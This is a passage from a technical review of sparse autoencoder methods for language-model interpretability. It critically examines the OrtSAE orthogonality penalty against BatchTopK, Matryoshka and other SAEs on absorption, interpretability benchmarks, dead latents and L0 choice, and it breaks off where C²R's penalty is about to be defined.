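The abstract of the OrtSAE paper claims that the method finds 9% more distinct features, where 9% is the share of OrtSAE's latents that were unique, not the increase over BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues compared one OrtSAE with one BatchTopK SAE and called a latent unique if its cosine with every latent in the other SAE was below 0.2. By this measure, 9% of the OrtSAE latents (about 5,900) and 1.5% of the BatchTopK latents (about 980) were unique, a difference of 7.5 percentage points.

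Part of this difference could arise without any new concepts. If a BatchTopK SAE has five similar columns where an OrtSAE has one, all five match that one column. The OrtSAE's other four columns can point elsewhere and may have no match in the BatchTopK SAE. They could count as unique without representing anything useful, since even a random direction, with a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09, would qualify.

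Dead latents, which never fire, could also inflate the count. In the retraining by Jin and colleagues, 4.61% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.06% of BatchTopK's. If the original OrtSAE had a similar proportion and the comparison included them, dead latents could make up as much as half of the 9%.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether an unmatched latent adds information by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. On GPT-2 small, latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while closer matches tended to increase it by representing the same information twice. One latent, for the phrase "make sure", had no match in the smaller SAE with a cosine similarity above about 0.3. When it was active, the smaller SAE's error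 rose by 0.589, about twice the rise in the larger one. The same test on OrtSAE's unique latents would show how many carry information that BatchTopK misses.

### Examples and a better test

A few examples go beyond geometry. Korznikov and colleagues looked for BatchTopK columns that a sum of a few OrtSAE columns could reproduce with a cosine above 0.95, then inspected the text on which the latents fired. A BatchTopK latent for "Queen" broke down into an OrtSAE latent for "Queen" and another for titles and royalty. One for "jaw" broke down into "jaw", the mouth in general, and the letters "aw". These parts are sensible, and it's encouraging that the OrtSAE has separate latents for them. But there are only four examples, and they don't establish whether the royalty latent fires on "Queen". If it doesn't, the decoder has separated the two concepts, but someone using that latent to find mentions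 of royalty would still miss "Queen".

In ordinary SAEs, the similarity of two latents' decoder columns is often a fair guide to how similarly they fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compared latents from two SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and found that decoder cosines above 0.5 predicted the similarity of their activations well, with an R² of 0.87. Those SAEs had no orthogonality penalty. When training pushes the cosines down directly, two latents may keep firing together while their decoder columns become less similar, so the relationship may not hold.

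Synthetic data would allow a cleaner test. In the benchmark audit, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. One score compares the SAE's decoder columns with the true directions, and another compares when its latents fire with when the true features occur. An orthogonality penalty that raised only the first score would have improved the decoder but not the encoder. Chanin scored five kinds of SAE, none of which had such a penalty.

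### When cosines and absorption disagree

Results for Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries encourage them to learn general latents first, show that the lowest cosine similarities don't come with the least absorption. The figures below, from Jin and colleagues, are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100. The TopK row reports a single run, and the other rows report means over seeds.

| SAE | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption rate |
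|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.331 | 0.268 |
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 |

The Matryoshka SAE's decoder columns overlapped much more than OrtSAE's, but its absorption rate was less than half as high. Korznikov and colleagues found the same pattern at layer 20, where the Matryoshka SAE had a cosine of 0.148 and an absorption rate of 0.015, compared with 0.112 and 0.095 for OrtSAE. TopK and BatchTopK have almost identical mean cosines but different absorption rates.

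Across OrtSAE runs with different numbers of chunks, overlap between decoder columns and absorption moved together. This fits the idea that separating the columns is one way to reduce absorption, but other changes to training can reduce it further while leaving more overlap.

The mean cosine is a poor guide to absorption across different kinds of SAE because it averages over the whole dictionary, while absorption depends on whether particular latents fire when they should. In the parent-and-child example, two columns can have a cosine of 0.24 with little absorption, whereas the "short" latent had fully replaced the general S latent at a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe.

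## Does the penalty make latents more interpretable or more useful?

Lower absorption helps someone who uses an SAE only if the latents become easier to understand or work better in practice. OrtSAE and BatchTopK score about the same on the usual test of interpretability and on tests of finding concepts and editing facts, but OrtSAE does better at removing a bias from a classifier. However, scores on several of these tests would barely change even if the penalty worked exactly as intended.

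### Describing what a latent responds to

An AutoInterp score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, leaving out dead ones. For each latent, they did the following:

1. Collect up to 10 passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for a short description of what activates the latent.
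3. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 on which the latent fires at various strengths and 50 random ones on which it doesn't.
4. Give the description to a second copy of the model and ask whether the latent fires on each passage.

The score is the proportion of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5. OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had similar scores at every L0.

Jin and colleagues ran a smaller version, with 128 latents per SAE and 15 test passages per latent, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. To check the judge, three people repeated the procedure for 30 latents, and their predictions agreed with GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. The table shows the scores at an L0 of 100. Each row after the first compares single runs.

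| SAEs trained on | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, mean over seeds | 0.931 | 0.930 | −0.001 |
| The same layer, 1 billion tokens | 0.931 | 0.907 | −0.024 |
| The same layer, The Pile | 0.921 | 0.920 | −0.001 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.932 | 0.954 | +0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.941 | 0.927 | −0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.922 | 0.921 | −0.001 |

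The 95% confidence intervals in the first row extend about 0.01 either side of each mean, so two single runs often differ by about 0.01 by chance. Two of the gaps are more than twice that size, but in opposite directions. Across the five single-run comparisons, OrtSAE's average is about 0.004 lower, too little to suggest a real difference. Levinson's small gain in description scores came from a different penalty and a different scoring test.

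### Why a latent with gaps can score well

AutoInterp is poorly suited to detecting absorption because it starts from the passages on which a latent fires. If a "starts with S" latent never fires on "short", the model that writes the description receives only examples where the latent works. It will probably write "words starting with S", and that description will be correct for all 50 test passages on which the latent fires.

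The gap can lower the score only if "short" appears in one of the random passages, and a rough calculation shows that the effect is small. Suppose a concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens, its latent misses a fifth of the cases, and each passage has 32 tokens. About 0.6% of random passages would contain a missed case, or an average of 0.3 out of 50. Even if the judge got all of these wrong, the score would fall by only 0.003. Halving the absorption rate would raise it by less than 0.002.

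In his audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin estimated that two AutoInterp scores must differ by 0.016 for the difference to be reliable, given 1,000 latents and one evaluation of each SAE. That is about ten times the gain in this example. The average gain over a whole SAE would be even smaller, since many of the sampled latents would have no gaps to repair.

The latent that causes the gap also scores well, because "the word 'short'" accurately describes when it fires, whether or not its decoder column also contains the direction for "starts with S". Splitting may even raise the average score, because a latent for commas is easier to describe than one for punctuation in general. If a penalty replaced narrow latents with broader ones, it could improve the dictionary but lower its AutoInterp score.

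A bad dictionary can also get a high interpretability score. When Jin and colleagues removed one component of their method to test its effect, the resulting SAE scored 0.987 on AutoInterp, the highest score in their paper. But it was much worse than BatchTopK at preserving the language model's predictions, scoring 0.844 compared with 0.960 on a scale where 1 means that substituting the SAE's output leaves the predictions unchanged. Its decoder columns also overlapped more than BatchTopK's.

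A better test for this purpose would be to collect passages that match the description "words starting with S" and count how often the latent fires on them. This would reveal that the latent doesn't fire on "short".

### Finding concepts and editing facts

Sparse probing measures whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept. To test for French text, for example, researchers select the latents whose average activation differs most between French and other texts, then train a linear classifier on those latents alone. The standard version uses five datasets, on subjects such as professions, languages and news topics. If an SAE splits a concept among many latents, the best single latent should identify it less accurately, so the test could detect some forms of splitting. Korznikov and colleagues found similar accuracy for OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

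RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether editing an SAE's latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, a researcher might replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model will place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. OrtSAE again matched the other two.

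### Removing a bias

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong information. For example, if all the doctors in its training data are men and everyone in one other profession is a woman, the classifier can use gender to predict profession. The test switches off the latents most strongly associated with gender, usually ten of them, and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the classifier does as well as one trained without the bias.

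Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether latents for similar categories are separate. It trains a classifier for each of several professions and switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others' accuracy.

| Test and SAEs | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korznikov and colleagues, L0 of 70** | | | |
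| SCR, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.308 | 0.322 | 0.385 |
| SCR, Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.103 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| **Jin and colleagues, L0 of 100** | | | |
| SCR, Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.035 | 0.086 | 0.117 |
| TPP, Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.0045 | 0.0061 | 0.0370 |

OrtSAE beat BatchTopK in every row, and Matryoshka beat both. Korznikov and colleagues also reported a 6% improvement in SCR on layer 12 and a modest improvement in TPP.

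Lower absorption could explain the SCR gains. If latents for particular words or professions have absorbed part of the gender direction, switching off the ten latents most associated with gender leaves some gender information in place. In an SAE with less absorption, more of that information should be in those ten latents.

The rankings fit this explanation. On both models in the first half of the table, the less absorption an SAE has, the higher its SCR score. The pattern also holds for a basic ReLU SAE, which had the most absorption and the lowest SCR scores (0.144 on Gemma and 0.060 on Llama). But these SAEs differ in other ways, so the pattern doesn't show that absorption causes the differences in SCR score.

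### What the "Queen" and "jaw" examples show

The previous section's examples, in which a BatchTopK latent breaks down into several OrtSAE latents, seem to be more direct evidence of interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues gave two more besides "Queen" and "jaw". A BatchTopK latent for climate terms broke down into one for climate terms and another for the wider environment and weather. A latent for the word "module" broke down into separate latents for the word itself, parts and segments, and complex systems.

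These matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. The best three of 65,536 random directions would together reach a cosine of only about 0.15 with the BatchTopK column, far below the required 0.95.

However, the selection rule can count a latent as a combination even when one component is very small. Each OrtSAE column needed a weight of at least 0.1 in the sum, but for nearly orthogonal columns of length 1, a component with that weight supplies only 1% of the squared length. A BatchTopK "Queen" latent could therefore have a cosine of 0.995 with the OrtSAE "Queen" latent and still count as a combination of "Queen" and royalty. A large royalty component would be much better evidence that the BatchTopK latent had merged two concepts.

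Because the four examples were selected, they also don't show how common such cases are or whether OrtSAE's latents are generally easier to interpret. Some OrtSAE latents may break down equally well into BatchTopK latents. A fair comparison would search for decompositions in both directions and have people judge a random sample of the results without knowing which SAE each came from. It would also report how many latents had no sensible decomposition.

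### Could the tests detect an improvement?

Chanin checked what each test responds to by damaging a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. In one, he shuffled the decoder columns, so that each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and adjusted the firing threshold to keep L0 about the same. The last column of the table gives the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs when each is tested once. These values come from a larger SAE for the same layer.

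| Test | Original SAE | Decoder shuffled | Random weights | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 | about 0.04 |

(The last TPP figure is calculated from Chanin's standard deviation with his formula.)

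AutoInterp and sparse probing use only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder did not change their scores. A penalty that separated the decoder columns but left the encoder unchanged would not change them either. Similar scores for OrtSAE and BatchTopK therefore suggest that any changes to the encoder were small or of a kind these tests miss, but they don't measure whether the decoder improved.

The SAE with random weights scored 0.694 on AutoInterp, only about 0.10 below the original. A difference of 0.02 between trained SAEs is therefore larger than it looks, about a fifth of that gap, but tests with few latents and one run per SAE may still miss it.

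RAVEL, SCR and TPP do depend on the decoder, so they are better tests for a benefit. But SCR and TPP have other problems. On Chanin's synthetic data, SCR scores with ten latents switched off had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the decoder's match to the true features, which is reasonably good. Yet an SAE given the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, better dictionaries tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.64).

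The correlation for ten latents also varied widely, from 0.90 to −0.10, across variations of the synthetic data. On Gemma, the SCR scores of both BatchTopK SAEs in the audit drifted downwards as training continued, although their reconstruction improved. TPP did worse on the synthetic data, with a correlation of −0.03 when ten latents were turned off. Chanin recommends against using either test to compare SAEs.

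Some of the gains in the earlier table fall below his thresholds. OrtSAE's SCR gain on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B was 0.014, less than half the smallest reliable difference for ten latents. The gains on Llama-3-8B (0.048) and in the retraining by Jin and colleagues (0.051) were above that threshold. The TPP gain of 0.0016 is too small to count, since the threshold was about 0.004 even in the least noisy setting in the audit. These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating a test on the same SAE, and training another SAE with a new seed adds more. Since two groups found SCR gains on two different models, the penalty probably changes something that the test measures, but the audit makes it less certain that this change is an improvement.

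Sparse probing was more reliable. On synthetic questions about single features, accuracy with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with decoder quality. With 16 latents, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate, so accuracy barely distinguished good SAEs from excellent ones. A newer version uses 113 datasets instead of five. With one latent, this lowers the smallest difference it can reliably detect from 0.035 to 0.004, so it would be better at detecting any benefit from the penalty. Neither group that trained OrtSAEs reported results on it.

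### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

The team behind OrtSAE later raised a broader doubt about these tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed random:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder columns kept their random starting directions and only the encoder learned.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the columns could turn, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
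- With a frozen encoder, the encoder rows stayed random while the firing threshold and the decoder learned.

If a test measures whether an SAE has learned real features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three by a wide margin. The table gives means over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.

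| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On AutoInterp, in a single run with 200 latents, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Freezing the encoder lowered scores more, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7.

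Across all the layers, models and SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained SAE was significantly better than the partly random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Their conclusion that partly random SAEs match trained ones is therefore too strong. Their summary compares the trained SAE with whichever random version did best on each test. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single version achieved both.

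The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to a new direction orthogonal to the starting one. That is far above the cosine expected by chance, so the columns have plenty of room to learn. The paper calculates that a random column is extremely unlikely to start close enough to a given feature to align closely with it under the constraint, but the column can still acquire a substantial component of that feature.

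Even so, some scores depend only weakly on the decoder. Keeping every decoder column fairly close to a random direction lowered the AutoInterp score by only 0.02. OrtSAE's penalty makes a smaller change, so it's unsurprising that AutoInterp doesn't detect it. RAVEL should be more sensitive because it uses the decoder, but its scores varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation for the fully trained SAE was 0.049, so two single runs could easily differ by 0.07. Similar RAVEL scores for OrtSAE and BatchTopK therefore don't rule out a moderate improvement or loss.

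Good reconstruction isn't a reliable substitute for these tests either. In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which gives each latent its own firing threshold) and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all among the most common.

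The frozen decoder would be a particularly useful comparison for OrtSAE. Its random columns overlap slightly less than OrtSAE's, so it achieves the separation that the penalty aims for without learning anything about the model. If OrtSAE clearly outperformed it on a test, the advantage could not come from low cosines alone. *Sanity Checks* recommends training all three partly random versions alongside any new type of SAE, but its experiments did not include OrtSAE.

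## What does the penalty cost, and what if real features are not orthogonal?

OrtSAE's penalty only slightly worsens reconstruction and lengthens training, but it leaves many more latents that never fire. The small loss in reconstruction is weak evidence that a language model's features are close to orthogonal, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well with directions that match none of the model's features.

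### Reconstruction and training time

On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues measured an explained variance of 0.836 for OrtSAE and 0.843 for BatchTopK, both at an L0 of 70. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.762 and 0.769. The drop of 0.007 on each model is a 3–5% relative increase in unexplained variance. Matryoshka SAEs fell much further below BatchTopK, by 0.032 on Gemma and 0.047 on Llama.

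The effect on the language model's predictions is smaller still. The table shows how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the original activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each figure is the published loss minus 2.4533, the loss without an SAE.

| L0 | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1090 | 0.1113 | 0.1253 |
| 70 | 0.0779 | 0.0786 | 0.0788 |
| 100 | 0.0619 | 0.0626 | 0.0628 |
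| 130 | 0.0487 | 0.0491 | 0.0492 |

At an L0 of 70, the penalty adds 0.0007. Raising L0 from 70 to 100 removes 0.016, so one or two more active latents per token would offset this increase. Jin and colleagues found no clear drop in performance when they retrained both SAEs. On their scale, where 1 means unchanged predictions, OrtSAE scored 0.9615 and BatchTopK 0.9621, with overlapping confidence intervals.

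Training took 325 minutes for BatchTopK, 361 for OrtSAE with 8 chunks (11% longer) and 340 with 64 chunks (4% longer). Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the 4% overhead, but their main experiments used 8 chunks, and absorption was higher with 64. Both OrtSAE times are for the version that computes the penalty on every fifth step. If those steps account for all of the extra 36 minutes with 8 chunks, computing the penalty on every step would add about three hours to the BatchTopK time, making training about 55% longer. The version that computes it on every fifth step performed about as well, so there is little reason to use the slower one.

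### Latents that never fire

Jin and colleagues measured dead-latent rates of 0.06% for BatchTopK and 4.61% for OrtSAE, or about 40 and 3,000 latents in a dictionary of 65,536. The penalty that Muchane and colleagues applied to encoder rows and decoder columns reduced the number of dead latents, so encouraging orthogonality does not necessarily produce more of them.

Losing 3,000 latents matters little if they would have been near-duplicates, but more if they would have represented rare concepts, since finding those is a main reason for training a large dictionary. Jin and colleagues suspect the lost latents would have represented rare concepts, because they expect a uniform penalty to disrupt rare latents before they stabilize. The earlier calculation for a rare child latent supports this in principle.

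Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. Its main support is that C²R, the method Jin and colleagues propose, scales its penalty by how strongly latents fire and leaves only 0.90% of them dead. But C²R also changes which latents fire, so the scaling may not explain the low dead rate. In their ablations, Jin and colleagues removed two other parts of C²R to see the effect of each, but kept the scaling. The 0.90% rate is also 15 times the rate for BatchTopK.

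Jin and colleagues did examine rare features by comparing the frequency of each of the 26 first letters with its absorption rate. Rare letters such as Q and X had no more absorption than common ones. This can't settle the conjecture about latents lost under an orthogonality penalty, because they used a BatchTopK SAE and measured absorption. Even Q is far more common than a concept that appears once in a million tokens. A direct test would follow latents of different frequencies through OrtSAE training, then repeat the run with the penalty switched on only after the latents had stabilized.

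### The case for nearly orthogonal features

A penalty with no other side effects would still do harm if it separated features that the model represents with similar directions. The argument that models avoid such similarity starts from how later layers might read a feature. A layer that projects the activation onto the feature's direction gets the feature's strength plus interference from every other active feature, equal to that other feature's strength times the cosine between the two directions.

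Suppose 70 features are active at strength 1, with random directions in 2,304 dimensions. If a model reads one feature by taking the dot product with its direction, the other 69 add an error of about 0.17 to the correct value of 1, which is tolerable. A single active feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the one being read adds an error of 0.5. Keeping feature directions apart therefore reduces the error in a model that reads features this way.

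A space of a few thousand dimensions could also hold far more nearly orthogonal features than any SAE has latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) traces this part of the argument to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about preserving distances in fewer dimensions. The lemma implies that the number of directions with all pairwise cosines below a fixed limit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

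That shows only that a model could arrange its features this way. A model can also read overlapping features more cleverly. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, projecting onto

$$\frac{f_1 - 0.5f_2}{0.75}$$

gives 1 for $f_1$ and 0 for $f_2$. This vector has length 1.15, so it picks up about 15% more interference from unrelated features. That is a modest cost, and the overlap may be useful. If algebra and geometry share a component, a later layer can respond to both through that component without learning about each one separately.

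### Two real features with a cosine of 0.5

Suppose a model has two real features with a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), and an SAE starts with a decoder column along each. A strong penalty could push the columns 90 degrees apart by turning each one 15 degrees outwards. If the first feature is much more common, its column might stay in place while the other turns the full 30 degrees. For each input, the table gives the calculated activations at which the two latents reconstruct it exactly.

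| | True directions | Both columns turn | Only the second turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared cosine between the columns | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Activations for $f_1$ alone | 1, 0 | 0.97, 0.26 | 1, 0 |
| Activations for $f_2$ alone | 0, 1 | 0.26, 0.97 | 0.50, 0.87 |
| Activations for both | 1, 1 | 1.22, 1.22 | 1.50, 0.87 |
| Error on $f_1$ if only its own latent fires | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Error on $f_2$ if only its own latent fires | 0 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

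With the true directions, each latent fires exactly when its feature is present. Once both decoder columns have turned away from those directions, exact reconstruction requires both latents to fire on every input that contains either feature. If $f_1$ is algebra and $f_2$ is geometry, the algebra latent also fires weakly on geometry. In the last column of the table, it fires at half strength on geometry without algebra. The other latent's direction there represents what geometry has that algebra lacks, so steering the model by adding that direction leaves out everything the two subjects have in common.

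A BatchTopK SAE may instead use only one latent and leave some error. The reconstruction loss then limits how far the columns turn apart, more so when the features are common. Let $a$ be each feature's weight in the reconstruction loss and $\kappa$ the weight of the pair's squared cosine, as in the earlier example of a rare child latent. If $a$ is ten times $\kappa$, turning both columns equally lowers the cosine only from 0.50 to 0.43. If $a$ is a tenth of $\kappa$, the cosine falls to 0.02. The penalty would therefore mainly distort rare features, whose $a$ is small.

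When both latents fire, the reconstruction error stays at zero even after the penalty separates their decoder columns, because the columns still span the same plane. The only drawback is an extra active latent. This weakens the test that Till proposed, in which good reconstruction under a penalty would suggest that real features are nearly orthogonal. OrtSAE passes that test, losing only 0.007 in explained variance, but a dictionary that had separated some overlapping features could pass it too.

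The same geometry can also result from splitting, as in the earlier example where latents for maths-plus-algebra and maths-plus-geometry replace three orthogonal ones for maths, algebra and geometry. Separating the latents could help here, since three orthogonal latents would describe the model better than two overlapping ones. The cosine is the same in both cases, so a penalty based on it treats them alike. The cases differ in whether the model uses the shared part as a concept of its own, which only an experiment on the model's behaviour could show. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R, which also uses decoder similarity to find redundant latents, may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

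### Orthogonal across levels, free within them

Costa and colleagues propose a more selective assumption. They draw on work by Park and colleagues, who found that language models tend to give a parent concept and its children orthogonal directions, while concepts at the same level often overlap. Costa and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of concept $i$ in a hierarchy, it requires

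$$d_i^\top d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever } \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

and places no restriction on concepts at the same level.

In a hierarchy with "animal" above "dog" and "cat", what is specific to dogs should be orthogonal to "animal", but the directions for "dog" and "cat" may overlap. OrtSAE's penalty is only partly at odds with this structure. When a "dog" latent absorbs "animal", the penalty pushes their decoder columns apart, as conditional orthogonality requires. When "dog" is closest to "cat", the penalty pushes those columns apart too, although their similarity may be real. The formula doesn't include the levels of the hierarchy, so it penalizes similarity between siblings in the same way as similarity between parent and child.

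Some concepts are even less suited to separate directions. Researchers have found that models place days of the week around a circle. Seven evenly spaced directions on a circle have a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours. A penalty can lower this cosine only by pushing latents out of the plane of the circle or by dropping some of them.

To test whether SAEs recover such structure, Costa and colleagues generated synthetic data from 20 known concepts in a two-level tree. There were 11 parents, three of which had three children each. They varied the similarity of concepts at the same level, then measured how well each SAE reproduced the similarities within levels and the separation between them. When the similarity was low, they found:

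- ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs kept the similarity between siblings, but absorption pulled children towards their parents.
- A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate, but gave siblings negative cosines that the true concepts did not have.
- Their own design, the Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), recovered both kinds of structure.

When siblings were very similar, the MP-SAE also made errors, keeping the levels apart but representing the similarities within them less accurately. The experiment did not include OrtSAE, whose penalty would probably help separate the levels but understate the similarity between siblings, especially those with a high true cosine. This is worth testing because the Matryoshka result shows that an SAE can avoid absorption and still misrepresent how sibling concepts relate, which an absorption score would not detect.

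An MP-SAE changes the encoder and needs no penalty on the decoder. An ordinary encoder computes all its activations at once, whereas this one chooses latents one at a time:

1. Find the decoder column that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that column's contribution.
3. Find the column that best matches what is left, and repeat for a set number of steps.

After each subtraction, the remainder is orthogonal to the column just used, so a near-duplicate of that column can account for little of the remainder. Two latents can have similar directions without both firing on the same input.

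Costa and colleagues also trained MP-SAEs on four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2. They measured overlap with the Babel score, which is the largest total absolute cosine between any one column and $r$ others. The MP-SAE dictionaries overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, but the latents they used together on an input overlapped less. The MP-SAEs also reconstructed the activations better at the same number of active latents. So low overlap across a whole dictionary is not necessary for good reconstruction, at least with this encoder. The encoder's subtraction step largely guarantees low overlap among latents that fire together, so that result is less impressive.

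These results don't show that the overlapping directions are the models' real features. The better reconstruction may just come from a more powerful encoder, and the main experiments did not use language models. Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a way to study hierarchical features, not as a better SAE in general, and expect it to be poorly suited to flat or heavily entangled features.

### Is there a right dictionary to find?

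The discussion so far assumes that a model has a definite set of features whose angles an SAE can get right or wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* challenges the idea that SAEs can identify such a set. In its experiments, larger SAEs contained information that smaller ones missed, yet a second SAE could break many latents into meaningful parts. The paper recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, unless another method can find basic units.

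The features an SAE learns depend on its random seed as well as its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents also appeared in SAEs with other seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

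Some evidence suggests that models do have definite features, including the stable features that *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports in embedding models. A model could also have definite features that current training only partly recovers. Disagreement between seeds shows that the SAE objective doesn't determine a single dictionary, but it doesn't show that no dictionary is right.

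If many dictionaries fit about equally well, an orthogonality penalty acts as a rule for choosing among them. It could be a good rule if it led different seeds to the same latents, but the published OrtSAE results don't show whether it does. Jin and colleagues found almost the same mean nearest-neighbour cosine across seeds (0.1038, with a confidence interval of ±0.0004), but two dictionaries can share that average and have few latents in common.

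Seed variation may also explain part of the 9% of OrtSAE latents reported to have no match in a BatchTopK SAE, since some latents might have no match in a second OrtSAE either. Comparing two OrtSAEs and two BatchTopK SAEs trained with different seeds would show how much of the 9% comes from the penalty.

### Overlap caused by the wrong L0

Decoder similarity may also be high simply because the SAE has too few active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five orthogonal features, of which an average of two are active per input. The first feature tends to occur with each of the others. The SAE learned all five correctly with an L0 of 2, but with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each took on part of the first feature, even though training started from the correct solution.

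Mixing lowers the SAE's reconstruction error because a latent that contains part of a correlated feature can partly reconstruct that feature when the feature's own latent has to stay off. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. *Sparse but Wrong* also proves that, in a simplified SAE, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when some inputs contain more features than the SAE can activate.

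The paper uses the mean absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder columns as a warning sign. In synthetic data whose features were orthogonal by construction, this mean was lowest at the true L0. A separate version with 50 features in 40 dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable, gave roughly the same result. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the mean rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best just above that point. A high mean cosine can therefore indicate that L0 is too low. The metric is less useful for finding the best L0, because on one Gemma layer the curve stayed nearly flat over a wide range.

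For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the main test case for OrtSAE, *Sparse but Wrong* estimates a correct L0 of 200–250. Korznikov and colleagues used values from 25 to 130, and Jin and colleagues from 60 to 120. If the estimate is right, all of these SAEs had too few active latents, which caused some of the overlap that the penalty reduced. Minimizing reconstruction error would then encourage latents to mix features, which the penalty discourages, and raising L0 would remove the conflict. No published experiment compares OrtSAE with BatchTopK at an L0 of 200, so it is unclear how much of the penalty's advantage would remain.

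The penalty also misses part of this kind of mixing. When two features rarely occur together, a low L0 leads the latent for each to include a negative amount of the other. Suppose several latents each have a weight of 1 on their own feature and −0.3 on one other feature that they all share. Each then has a cosine of −0.29 with the shared feature's latent, which OrtSAE ignores, and only 0.08 with each of the others, which is no more than chance would produce.

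Training with the penalty also makes decoder similarity less useful for choosing L0. In an ordinary SAE, a high mean cosine between decoder directions can be a sign that L0 is too low. An OrtSAE may have a low mean cosine at any L0, because the penalty reduces it directly. Researchers would have to choose L0 another way, such as by sparse probing or by first training a set of SAEs without the penalty.

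## Do penalties on activations or nested dictionaries do better?

C²R, which penalises latents' activations, and Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, both showed less absorption than OrtSAE in published tests. C²R's advantage is small and may come from pushing decoder columns further apart. Matryoshka SAEs usually have a larger advantage because their general latents have to reconstruct activations without the specific ones. But they take longer to train, reconstruct activations less accurately and tend to blend correlated features.

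### How C²R works

C²R stands for Cross-sample Consistency Regularization. Jin and colleagues compute the penalty as follows:

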